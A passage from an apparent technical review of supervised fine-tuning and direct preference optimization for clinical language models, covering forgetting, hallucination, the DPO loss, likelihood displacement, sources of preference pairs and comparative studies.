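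The total number of examples can also be misleading when one answer is rare. Only 7 percent of the bone marrow training reports described the untreated disease the researchers were looking for, so a set of 72 would contain about five. A team should count its examples of the rarest label that matters. It can then train on part of the data first, as Liu and colleagues did. If the validation score is still rising when the last examples are added, more labeling will probably help.

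### Writing notes from conversations

Free text is harder to judge than a table of extracted facts. In the June 2026 note-writing study mentioned earlier, Ahmed and Sadeque tuned four models to turn a conversation into a section of a clinical note. They used a public dataset that pairs clinical notes with simulated conversations. It has 1,201 pairs for training, 100 for validation and two test sets of 200 each. To fit the work on one modest processor, they stored the frozen weights in 8 bits and cut off conversations at 512 tokens.

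| Tuned model | ROUGE-1 (word overlap with the reference note) | Physician's overall rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.457 | 4.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.456 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.389 | 4.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.369 | 4.44 |

Mistral's wording was much further from the reference notes than Llama 3 8B's, but the physician liked both models' notes equally well. Only one physician rated the notes, so the small differences between the top three may mean nothing.

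The researchers also tripled the training set to about 3,600 pairs by translating the original pairs into French and Spanish and back into English, which varied the wording but added no new patients. The two models they trained on the larger set both did worse, with ROUGE-1 falling to 0.413 for Llama 3 8B and 0.368 for Mistral.

Ahmed and Sadeque did not report results for the same models before tuning. They compared their scores with published results for older models such as Flan-T5-Large, and Llama 3 8B did better. The study is good evidence that cheap hardware can produce a usable note-writing model, but it is unknown how much of the quality came from SFT and how much Llama 3 could have managed with a good prompt.

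### A model for diabetes

*Reflection- and Curriculum-Based Instruction Tuning for Diabetes-Specialized Large Language Models* (Hwang, Namayanja and Park, 2026) did include the untuned model. The researchers gathered material on diabetes from two medical instruction datasets and two collections of recipes and nutrition data, and used GPT-4 to write more examples. They scored each example in two ways. The first compared how hard the answer was for the model to predict with and without the instruction, and they preferred examples where the instruction did not make the answer too easy to predict. The second measured how easily the model could guess the instruction from the answer, which is difficult if the answer is vague. GPT-4 rewrote the weak examples, and the researchers dropped those that still failed. Finally, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for two epochs, going from easy examples to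 hard ones.

They tested the model on the diabetes questions from five public datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Untuned | Tuned on the initial data | Full method | GPT-4o-mini, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam questions | 34 | 41 | 44 | 75 |
| Medical entrance exam questions | 30 | 37 | 53 | 75 |
| Questions about research abstracts | 55 | 69 | 78 | 100 |
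| Whether one clinical statement follows from another | 21 | 41 | 39 | 75 |
| Extracting drug side effects | 30 | 32 | 39 | 5 |

Ordinary SFT raised average accuracy across the five tests from 34 to 44 percent. Selecting and rewriting the training examples raised it to 50 percent, and ordering them by difficulty added less than one percentage point.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and old commercial model, still scored highest on four of the five tests without fine-tuning. Its scores of exactly 75 and 100 percent suggest that those tests had very few questions, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Its 5 percent score on side effects may be partly due to answers in the wrong format, which SFT is good at correcting.

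The researchers also had their model and GPT-4 each write ten daily meal plans. The tuned model's plans scored 0.66 percent higher than GPT-4's on an index of diet quality and raised blood sugar about 1.5 percent less in a computer simulation. Ten plans are too few to conclude much from such small differences. No clinician or dietitian rated any of the model's output. GPT-4, which had written much of the training data, graded the written answers and may have favored text that resembled its own.

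### Better style without more knowledge

SFT can make a model's answers sound like a doctor's without making them more accurate. *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in an earlier generation of models. It compared ChatDoctor, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on medical conversations, with Llama 2 Chat, a general model of the same size. ChatDoctor's written answers were closer to expert references (62.3 against 58.0 on a measure of similarity in meaning), so a reader comparing them would have picked ChatDoctor. But it got fewer multiple-choice questions right, 42.8 percent against 45.9. ChatDoctor still beat the older Llama model it was tuned from, which got 31.9 percent, so its training did help.

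The diabetes model shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 rated the naturalness of its replies to patients' questions at 0.65 out of 1 before tuning and 0.93 after. The same model answered 44 percent of the licensing exam questions correctly, and a patient would have trouble recognizing its errors from the prose.

A team can catch this by scoring factual accuracy separately from writing quality. For a summary, a clinician can list the diagnoses, drugs and doses that must appear and count how many the model got right.

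### Forgetting other skills

Training a model on one task can damage its ability to do others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, measured it in Qwen 2.5 7B after SFT on about 19,700 medical questions with expert answers. The model's score on new medical questions rose from 35.3 to 44.8 percent, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 91.8 to 36.4 percent.

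A common explanation is that the reference answers differ too much from what the model would have written itself, so training has to change the weights a lot to make those answers probable. To reduce this difference, Karan and colleagues gave the original model each question with its expert answer, had it rewrite the answer in its own words, and trained on the result. The medical score was slightly higher, at 45.7 percent, and arithmetic fell only to 82.1 percent. A more elaborate version of the method did about equally well, but neither version preserved all of the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 68.7 percent to 61.4 with ordinary SFT and to 57.1 with the rewritten answers.

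Other studies disagree about how bad forgetting is. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a drop from 86.1 to 81.3 on general tests after medical SFT. A modified loss function, which gives less weight to reference tokens that contradict a confident prediction, kept the score at 84.5 without hurting medical performance. Outside medicine, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), which adapted models to German clinical text, found no catastrophic forgetting on German general tests and sometimes a small improvement. The training included continued pretraining, so the result does not isolate the effect of SFT. The learning rate, the number of epochs and the style of the answers all differ between these studies, and any of them could explain the different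 results.

Another remedy is to mix general examples into the training data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a mix in which only 17 percent of the examples are medical.

Poor arithmetic is acceptable in a model that a hospital uses only to extract tumor sites, but not in one that drafts dosing advice by body weight. Forgetting may also affect a model's ability to keep to a format or refuse a dangerous request (a later section covers refusals). Testing only the new task doesn't reveal these losses. The diabetes researchers, for instance, write that their training order prevented forgetting, but they tested only on diabetes questions. The simplest check is to run the same general tests before and after tuning. With LoRA, a hospital can also switch off the adapter to use the original model for other work.

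### Inventing facts

SFT is a risky way to teach a model new facts because it can make the model less accurate on questions it could already answer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted simple questions, such as which country a city is in, by whether Qwen 2.5 1.5B could already answer them. They then trained the model on 8,000 questions it could answer and 8,000 it could not, and tested it on other questions it could answer before training. Accuracy on the test questions first reached 93 percent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when they trained the model only on questions it could already answer.

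*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) recounts one explanation from earlier work, that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues found that interference between similar facts explains more of the damage. After learning that the invented city Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes as names, the model lost almost nothing, even with a million new facts. If the same is true in medicine, new drugs could be a particular problem, because their names often resemble those of older drugs in the same class.

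LoRA alone did not stop the model from forgetting old facts, but two remedies helped. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on the old facts at 93 percent, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. This approach suits a team that wants to teach a format, though it conflicts with Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA works better with adapters on all layers. The other remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions drift from those of an earlier, frozen copy. With it, the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

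These experiments used encyclopedia facts, and there is little direct evidence from medicine. The note-writing models show a related fault. When a conversation did not make the patient's gender clear, all four models mostly wrote "he". Ahmed and Sadeque suspect bias in the pretraining data, and they also found wrong pronouns in the dataset itself. The training format may have contributed too, because SFT rewards the model for guessing when a reference note states something the conversation does not contain. A new prompt that told the models to work out the gender from context did not significantly improve the results.

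A team can look for such gaps before training. For summaries and notes, a clinician can check that the input supports every statement in the reference answer, and either delete unsupported statements or add the missing information to the input. For question answering, the team can ask the untuned model each question several times. If the model never gets a fact right, retrieval is a better way to supply it.

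## How direct preference optimization works and where the pairs come from

SFT has no direct way to teach a model that one mistake matters more than another, but a preference pair can isolate a specific mistake. For example, two ultrasound reports might be identical except that the preferred one correctly places a cyst in the left kidney and the rejected one wrongly places it in the right. Most real pairs differ in more ways than this, and what a model learns from DPO depends heavily on how the pairs were made.

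### From preferences to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived DPO from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, called a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards. DPO has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model.

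The derivation starts with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for how people choose between two options. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers answer *y*⁺ to answer *y*⁻ is

*P*(*y*⁺ preferred) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. Only the difference between the rewards matters.

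RLHF does not simply maximize the reward, because the model could then drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model, and a number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The ideal model *p*\* gives each answer the probability

*p*\*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

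In other words, it takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them toward answers with high rewards. *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But solving the equation for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [*p*\*(*y* | *x*) / *p*ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains depends only on the language model and the reference model. DPO puts the model in training, *p*, in place of the ideal one and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

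*L* = −log σ(β log [*p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [*p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*ref(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

This is the loss of an ordinary classifier that has to pick the preferred answer out of two.

DPO takes longer per step than SFT because the software scores both answers in each pair with two models, the one being trained and the reference model. Savage and colleagues needed roughly two to four times as many processor hours for DPO as for SFT. Rafailov and colleagues generate the answers with the SFT model and have people compare them. They recommend running SFT on the preferred answers first if the pairs come from another source, so that the reference model has already been trained on that kind of text.

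### A worked example

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 8. The log-ratios are then 2 and −8, a difference of 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, so the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.313.

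These changes are small per token. A fall of 8 in the natural log probability of a rejected answer makes the whole answer about 3,000 times less likely, but spread over 200 tokens it lowers the probability of each token by only about 4 percent.

β determines how far the model has to move before the loss levels off. With β at 0.5, a gap of 2 would already bring the loss down to 0.313. A high β therefore keeps the model close to the reference model, while a low one allows bigger changes and more damage to what the model learned before. Savage and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The four other medical DPO studies described below with their settings all used 0.1.

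The loss also gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. Each pair's influence on the model's parameters is proportional to σ(rejected answer's reward − preferred answer's reward), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 after the changes in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

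The loss depends on the gap alone, so very different changes can produce the same value.

| | Change in log-probability, preferred answer | Change in log-probability, rejected answer | Gap | Loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | +2 | −8 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both answers fall | −3 | −13 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the correct answer is about 20 times less likely than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When both answers become less likely, the probability shifts to other answers, and the DPO loss does not control which ones.

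Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while other words, including "Yes", became more likely. The model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so an update that makes "Never" less likely tends to make "No" less likely too. Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to another good answer, such as "no" in lower case.

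Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that the missing probability tends to go to the answer that was most probable before DPO. They trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, but left its most probable answer out of both sets. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted one. If an SFT model's most probable answer is wrong and is not among the rejected answers, DPO may therefore make that mistake more common. Displacement also occurs outside the training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in the probability of both preferred and rejected answers on test data.

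One remedy is to remove the pairs whose two answers the model represents most similarly. Razin and colleagues identify these pairs with a score calculated from the model's internal activity. Another remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answer, so that training also directly pushes up its probability. Jian and colleagues go further and combine SFT and DPO in a single optimization problem instead of running one after the other. In a test on refusing unsafe requests, removing similar pairs worked better than adding the SFT loss.

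Removing pairs with similar answers is a problem in medicine, because the two kidney reports would probably be among the first removed. A team that needs such pairs might do better to keep them and add the SFT loss. It should also record the log-probability of the preferred answers on its validation set, since the DPO loss can improve even while that log-probability falls. If it does fall, the team can read a sample of new answers to see whether the model has moved to something equally good or something worse.

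### Ways of making medical pairs

Few hospitals have preference pairs ready to use. The table lists common ways to make them and, for each, one way the model can reduce the loss without learning what the team wanted.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What the pairs can teach | Shortcut they invite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one clinicians rank higher | One they rank lower | What clinicians value | Longer or more confident answers, if clinicians tend to favor them |
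| A clinician's edited version | The model's draft | Which faults clinicians correct | Adding facts that are not in the input |
| The correct exam answer | A random wrong option | Choosing a diagnosis or treatment | Ruling out only the implausible options |
| A stronger model's answer | A weaker model's answer | Generally better writing | Copying the stronger model's style |
| The original report | The model's own defective report | Avoiding errors this model really makes | Copying the original's wording |
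| A version rewritten by a model | The text before rewriting | One chosen change, such as a gentler tone | Copying anything else the rewriting changed |

Ranking answers is usually easier for clinicians than writing them. The review *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* describes training a reward model on expert practitioners' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. The same rankings could supply DPO pairs, and four ranked answers give six pairs.

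Edits are even easier to collect, because clinicians already correct the drafts that a model writes for them. But Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 encounters from software that drafts notes from recorded visits, and estimated that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a recent test result that the model never received. The addition may be correct, but training on it teaches the model to write test results that are not in its input.

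The real notes are private, so the researchers, most of them affiliated with the documentation company Abridge, ran their training experiments on public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the clinician had written. Fine-tuning on the edited summaries brought the models closer to the clinicians' own summaries on several measures, but also increased unsupported content. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before fine-tuning, along with edits that only reflected personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points, they kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the added errors. These models learned from the edited text itself. A DPO pair made from the same edit could be worse, because an unsupported test result might be the clearest difference between the pair's two answers.

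Savage and colleagues used methods that took less work. For exam questions, they used a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected answer. Some wrong options are so implausible that the model would never have chosen them, and the pairs may not include the mistake it would have made. For triage, they used the label the physician had not chosen. With only two labels, the rejected one adds no information, so any advantage over SFT has to come from the way DPO trains. For summaries, they marked GPT-4's version as preferred and Llama 2's as rejected. GPT-4 also graded the results, so a model that had mainly learned GPT-4's style could still score well.

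Pairs can also teach tone. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), the rejected answer is a doctor's original reply and the preferred answer is a more soothing version of it. The original may contain good advice, and if the soothing version weakens a warning to go to the emergency department, the model learns to weaken such warnings too.

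### Removing invented earlier exams

An early medical use of DPO aimed to reduce unsupported comparisons in chest X-ray reports. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so a model trained on their reports may write that an opacity has increased when it has no earlier image. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to remove such comparisons from 19,806 reports. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Each edited report was the preferred answer, and the original was the rejected one.

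The two reports in such a pair share most of their lines. The researchers therefore tried the standard DPO loss, a version that gave the shared lines half weight, and a version that ignored them.

| Model | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | Reports with a major error, out of 33 checked by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.34 | 64% |
| SFT on the edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
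| DPO, standard loss | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

The half-weight version removed the most invented comparisons, but it also produced the most reports with major errors. The error count comes from only 33 reports, but an automatic measure of clinical accuracy also fell significantly on the full set of 1,383 studies. A team that judged the models only by invented comparisons would have picked the least accurate one. The model was built on Llama 2, and its high error rate even before tuning is weak evidence about current systems.

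Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the DPO loss was necessary, because SFT on the same edited reports had made almost no difference. That conclusion seems too strong. GPT-4 had removed only about 60 percent of the comparisons, and by the researchers' keyword count, the edited reports still contained about 1.2 such lines each. The SFT model wrote 1.3 per report, closely matching its training data, so SFT on properly cleaned reports might have worked. The experiment does show that DPO can use imperfect data, since the original reports had about three such lines each and the model could learn from the difference between the two versions.

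### Rewriting nursing notes

In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Mistral 7B to rewrite intensive care nurses' informal notes in standard prose. They built 21,210 preference pairs from 8,838 notes on patients with heart failure. A GPT model wrote the preferred answers, and experts checked them. The rejected answers were either Mistral's own attempts or the nurses' original notes. Training took one to two hours on a single high-end processor.

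Clinical experts rated the accuracy of the tuned model's notes at 79.6 out of 100, compared with 65.2 for the untuned model. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the GPT text, rose from 0.173 to 0.318.

The paper's example casts doubt on the accuracy ratings. A nurse recorded that a ventilator's end-expiratory pressure was down to 7.5, its inspiratory pressure to 22 and the oxygen level to 50 percent. In the tuned model's version, the inspiratory pressure fell from 12 to 7.5 and the oxygen level from 60 to 50 percent. The 12 and the 60 are not in the note, and 7.5 was the end-expiratory pressure. Untuned Mistral also confused the pressures, but it did not invent any starting values. The table with this example gives the nurse's note an accuracy score of 60, lower than either model's version, although the note was the only source of facts, so the ratings probably reflect how polished the text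 looked.

Every preferred answer had the GPT model's style, so one would expect this result if the model took the shortcut. Fan and colleagues did not test SFT on the GPT text, which would have been the simplest way to teach that style.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Pairs can focus on errors that the model actually makes. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a Chinese hospital. A doctor calls out short findings during a scan, such as "liver cyst, 1.2 by 1.1", and a model expands them into a full report. The researchers first tuned Qwen3 8B with SFT on 21,540 sets of findings and reports, and included the hospital's report templates in the prompts.

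The SFT model then wrote a report for every set of findings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each one from 1 to 5. If a report scored below 3 for accuracy or completeness, it became the rejected answer in a pair, and the original report became the preferred one. This produced 1,804 pairs, about 8 percent of the data. Many involve rare diseases or ambiguous findings, since the model already handled the simple cases. For instance, a doctor might mention an enlarged gallbladder, then gallstones, then a size of 8.6 by 4.6. A physician would know that the size refers to the gallbladder, but the SFT model could attach it to the stones.

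GPT-4.1 rated the reports' accuracy at 4.62 out of 5 after SFT and 4.82 after DPO. Changing β or the adapter rank made little difference. In a blinded comparison of 50 cases from daily practice, three specialists preferred the model's report in 12 percent of cases and the doctor's in 16 percent, and rated the rest as equal. They did not see reports from the pre-DPO model, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the improvement.

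The quality of the pairs depends on the model judge, Gemini, because an error it misses never becomes a rejected answer. The system also relies on one hospital's templates, and Hao and colleagues left out heart and pregnancy scans.

### Separating clinical errors from wording

Hao and colleagues paired whole reports. In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue against this for reports written from medical images. A radiologist's report and a model's report on the same X-ray differ in phrasing and sentence order as well as in findings. DPO does not separate these differences, so a model can reduce the loss by sounding more like the radiologist while still missing a pleural effusion.

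The DPO-Clin method first compares the findings in the two reports and lists those that the model invented, missed or wrongly marked as present or absent. GPT-4o uses the list to write a new preferred report, which keeps the model's wording but corrects its findings. The method also looks for another patient's image that fits the rejected report. It reverses the preference when that image is in the prompt, so the model cannot learn to favor one report regardless of the image.

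When the researchers used the radiologists' original reports instead of the rewritten ones, word overlap (BLEU-1) rose slightly, from 0.522 to 0.526, but F1 for 14 types of chest finding fell from 0.654 to about 0.64. The model had scored 0.627 before DPO, so the original reports gave only about half the improvement in F1. When GPT-4o rewrote the reports without the list of findings and nothing else changed, F1 dropped to 0.615, lower than before DPO.

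The evidence for matching the wording is weaker without the reversed images. On a second model, standard DPO with DPO-Clin's pairs reached an F1 of 0.420, averaged over the 14 findings, the same score as MMedPO, an earlier method that gives clinically relevant pairs more weight. DPO-Clin scored higher, at 0.437, only when it included the reversed images. All of these scores were computed automatically, so they do not show whether radiologists would find the reports safer.

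UltraReporter may have avoided the wording problem because SFT had already taught it the hospital's phrasing. Before DPO, it scored 88 out of 100 on BLEU-4, a stricter measure of word overlap, while the main X-ray model in the DPO-Clin study scored 26. UltraReporter's reports therefore probably differed from the originals mostly in content. It may be worth checking how closely an SFT model matches the reference style before paying for rewritten pairs.

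*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) presents DPO's equal weighting of every token as an advantage, because its task requires sound reasoning throughout the answer as well as the right treatment. The disagreement may arise because the tasks differ, since an argument for a treatment can go wrong in any sentence, while two X-ray reports may differ in a single finding.

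Matching the wording also makes the two answers more alike, and Razin and colleagues found that the most similar pairs were the most likely to cause displacement. Hu, Luo and colleagues do not report whether their preferred reports became more or less probable during training. Until someone measures this on medical reports, it is hard to know how similar the two answers in a pair should be.

### Learning without pairs

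Some clinics have only single answers that users marked as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up button. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from these without a second answer to the same prompt. GRPO, introduced earlier, needs no stored answers. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If one of four answers to an exam question is correct, it becomes more likely and the other three become less likely. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists GRPO among the methods that save memory by doing without a critic, an extra model that older reinforcement learning methods use to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO is easiest to use when a program can check the answer,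 as with a diagnosis code. For a discharge summary, the scores usually have to come from a model judge, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

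## Studies that compare SFT with DPO on clinical tasks

Few researchers have tuned one model with both methods on the same clinical task. Savage and colleagues made the broadest comparison and concluded that SFT is enough for simple tasks and that adding DPO helps with more complex ones. Newer studies support parts of this conclusion, but in some of them DPO made no difference or ruined a working model.

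### Four tasks and two models

Savage and colleagues fine-tuned the instruct checkpoints of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each task, they ran SFT with several settings, picked the best model and trained it further with DPO. All their DPO results come from models that had both kinds of training.

For classification, the models had to distinguish a possible urinary tract infection from pyuria (white blood cells in the urine) without symptoms. GPT-4 wrote 800 short cases and three physicians edited them. The researchers used 300 for training and 200 for testing. For clinical reasoning, the models trained on 4,095 licensing exam questions and answered 410 others without seeing the answer options. At least two physicians graded each answer, and they agreed 97.2 percent of the time.

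In the summarization task, the models condensed synthetic discharge notes into two or three sentences. They were trained on 4,500 notes and tested on 300. The triage task used real messages from patients at Stanford clinics, 1,300 for training and 200 for testing. The models classified each message by whether it was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it.

| Task and measure | Llama 3, untuned | Llama 3, SFT | Llama 3, DPO | Mistral, untuned | Mistral, SFT | Mistral, DPO |
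|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Reasoning (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries (rating out of 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage, who should answer (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Triage, urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Savage and colleagues tested five outcomes, so they counted a difference as significant only if *p* was below 0.01. By that standard, DPO beat SFT with both models on reasoning, summaries and choosing who should answer, but on urgency triage only with Llama.

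Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. When Mistral chose who should answer, its F1 after SFT was 0.52 according to the abstract and 0.58 according to the main text, so DPO added either 14 points or 8. The size of the classification dataset is given as 700 in one place and 800 in another. The abstract also gives a lower figure than the main text for DPO's computing time, though the time was short in absolute terms. On one high-end processor, 1,000 steps of training on summaries took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO.

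The gain on summarization is the weakest. DPO added 0.13 points for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral, but GPT-4 graded the summaries and had also written the ones the models were trained to imitate. For triage, a single physician, who was one of the researchers, labeled 2,400 messages, and the researchers then excluded those that were ambiguous or needed no reply. The triage scores therefore measure how well a model reproduces one doctor's decisions on fairly clear messages, and a clinic's inbox would be harder to triage.

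### Why DPO did better at triage

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO allows deeper comprehension because the model also sees wrong answers. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fit triage well, because with only two labels the rejected one adds no information. Let *d* be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. If the model gives almost no probability to anything else, the two losses are

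SFT: −log σ(*d*)

DPO: −log σ(β(*d* − *d*ref))

where *d*ref is the same difference in the reference model. Both losses depend only on *d*, but they differ in how far they push. The SFT loss is almost zero once *d* reaches 4, but with β at 0.1, DPO keeps pushing until *d* has risen by about 40. DPO may simply have trained the models harder.

The SFT scores are further evidence of this. After SFT on 1,300 labeled messages, Llama's F1 for choosing who should answer had risen only from 0.55 to 0.58, although DPO later produced a much larger gain from the same labels. The search for good settings also favored DPO. Savage and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT. If they combined the same four with each of their three values of β, they had twelve DPO models to choose from when they compared performance on the 100 messages used for selection.

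A small experiment outside medicine supports this reading. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained a model about the size of GPT-2 to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. DPO alone could match a competitive SFT model when the preference pairs closely mirrored the labels. Adding DPO to a strong SFT model brought only small gains, and those depended on the task.

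The claim that SFT is enough for simple tasks also has a counterexample, which the published version of the study leaves out. The preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), included a fifth task, finding the cause of hyponatremia (low blood sodium). The 1,200 cases had identical wording and differed only in three laboratory values. Llama's F1 was 0.18 both before tuning and after SFT. It rose to 0.27 after DPO, but the increase was not significant (*p* = 0.79). Mistral's F1 stayed between 0.16 and 0.18. Giving every patient the same diagnosis would score about 0.17 if F1 is averaged over the three possible causes, so the models had learned almost nothing.

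This task has a clearer rule than message triage because each cause corresponds to certain ranges of values. "Simple" can therefore only mean something like recognizing words in a passage. A hospital that needs to apply numeric cutoffs should use ordinary code.

### Exam questions

The reasoning result is the best evidence for DPO in the study by Savage and colleagues. Physicians graded the answers, and the test set was reasonably large. DPO raised accuracy by 8 percentage points with Llama and 7 with Mistral, though both models still got most of the questions wrong.

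DPO achieved much less in a far smaller model. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with 0.1 billion weights, then tuned a separate copy for each set of exam questions that had training data. For DPO, they paired the correct answer to each question with each wrong answer.

| Test | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 57.9% | 58.2% |
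| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| Average | 37.0% | 38.4% |

The average gain of 1.4 points is about as large as the variation between training runs on some of these tests. Half of the gain comes from MMLU, where a version without the medical pretraining reached 31.1 percent after SFT alone. Guessing would score 25 percent on the licensing exam.

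During the same training, the average gap in log-probability between correct and wrong answers, which DPO is designed to widen, grew from 0.10 to 0.54. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not supply missing knowledge. That would also explain why the larger models gained more, since they had more medical knowledge. Teams training their own models can't rely on a growing gap between preferred and rejected answers as a sign that the model's answers will improve.

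### Extra training or better training

A model that goes through SFT and then DPO has had more training than one that stops after SFT. Savage and colleagues trained until the validation error leveled off, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have helped, but they did not compare DPO with a second round of SFT.

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared DPO with matched SFT training in models that read medical images. Several versions of DPO raised accuracy on questions about images by 0.3 to 3.3 points for one model and 0.5 to 4.1 for another, and matched SFT gave comparable gains. On captions and reports, some versions of DPO improved some scores and others made them worse, often by no more than the difference between two runs of the same method. At least for image questions, gains attributed to DPO in a study without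 a matched SFT model may therefore come from the extra training rather than from DPO itself.

*StethoLM* (2026) reports another null result. The model answers questions about recordings of heart and lung sounds. After SFT, the researchers trained it on about 2,400 preference pairs with a variant of DPO designed for inputs other than text. The model learned to favor the preferred answers, but its performance on the clinical tasks did not improve.

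One reason for such failures may be the shortcut described in the previous section, in which a model learns the style of the preferred answers. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found this shortcut in models that read medical images. When the preferred answers were reference texts from the supervised data, training made the models better at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers but no more accurate clinically. Of the methods compared, standard DPO put the least weight on the phrases that determine whether an answer is medically correct.

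The clearest result in DPO's favor comes from a task that depends mostly on how something is said. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to help people reframe how they explain bad events to themselves. The researchers compared DPO with SFT that used only the preferred answers, so any advantage of DPO had to come from the rejected answers or the DPO loss. A model scored the results.

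| Quality of the reply | Untuned | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in how the person explains the event | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.65 |
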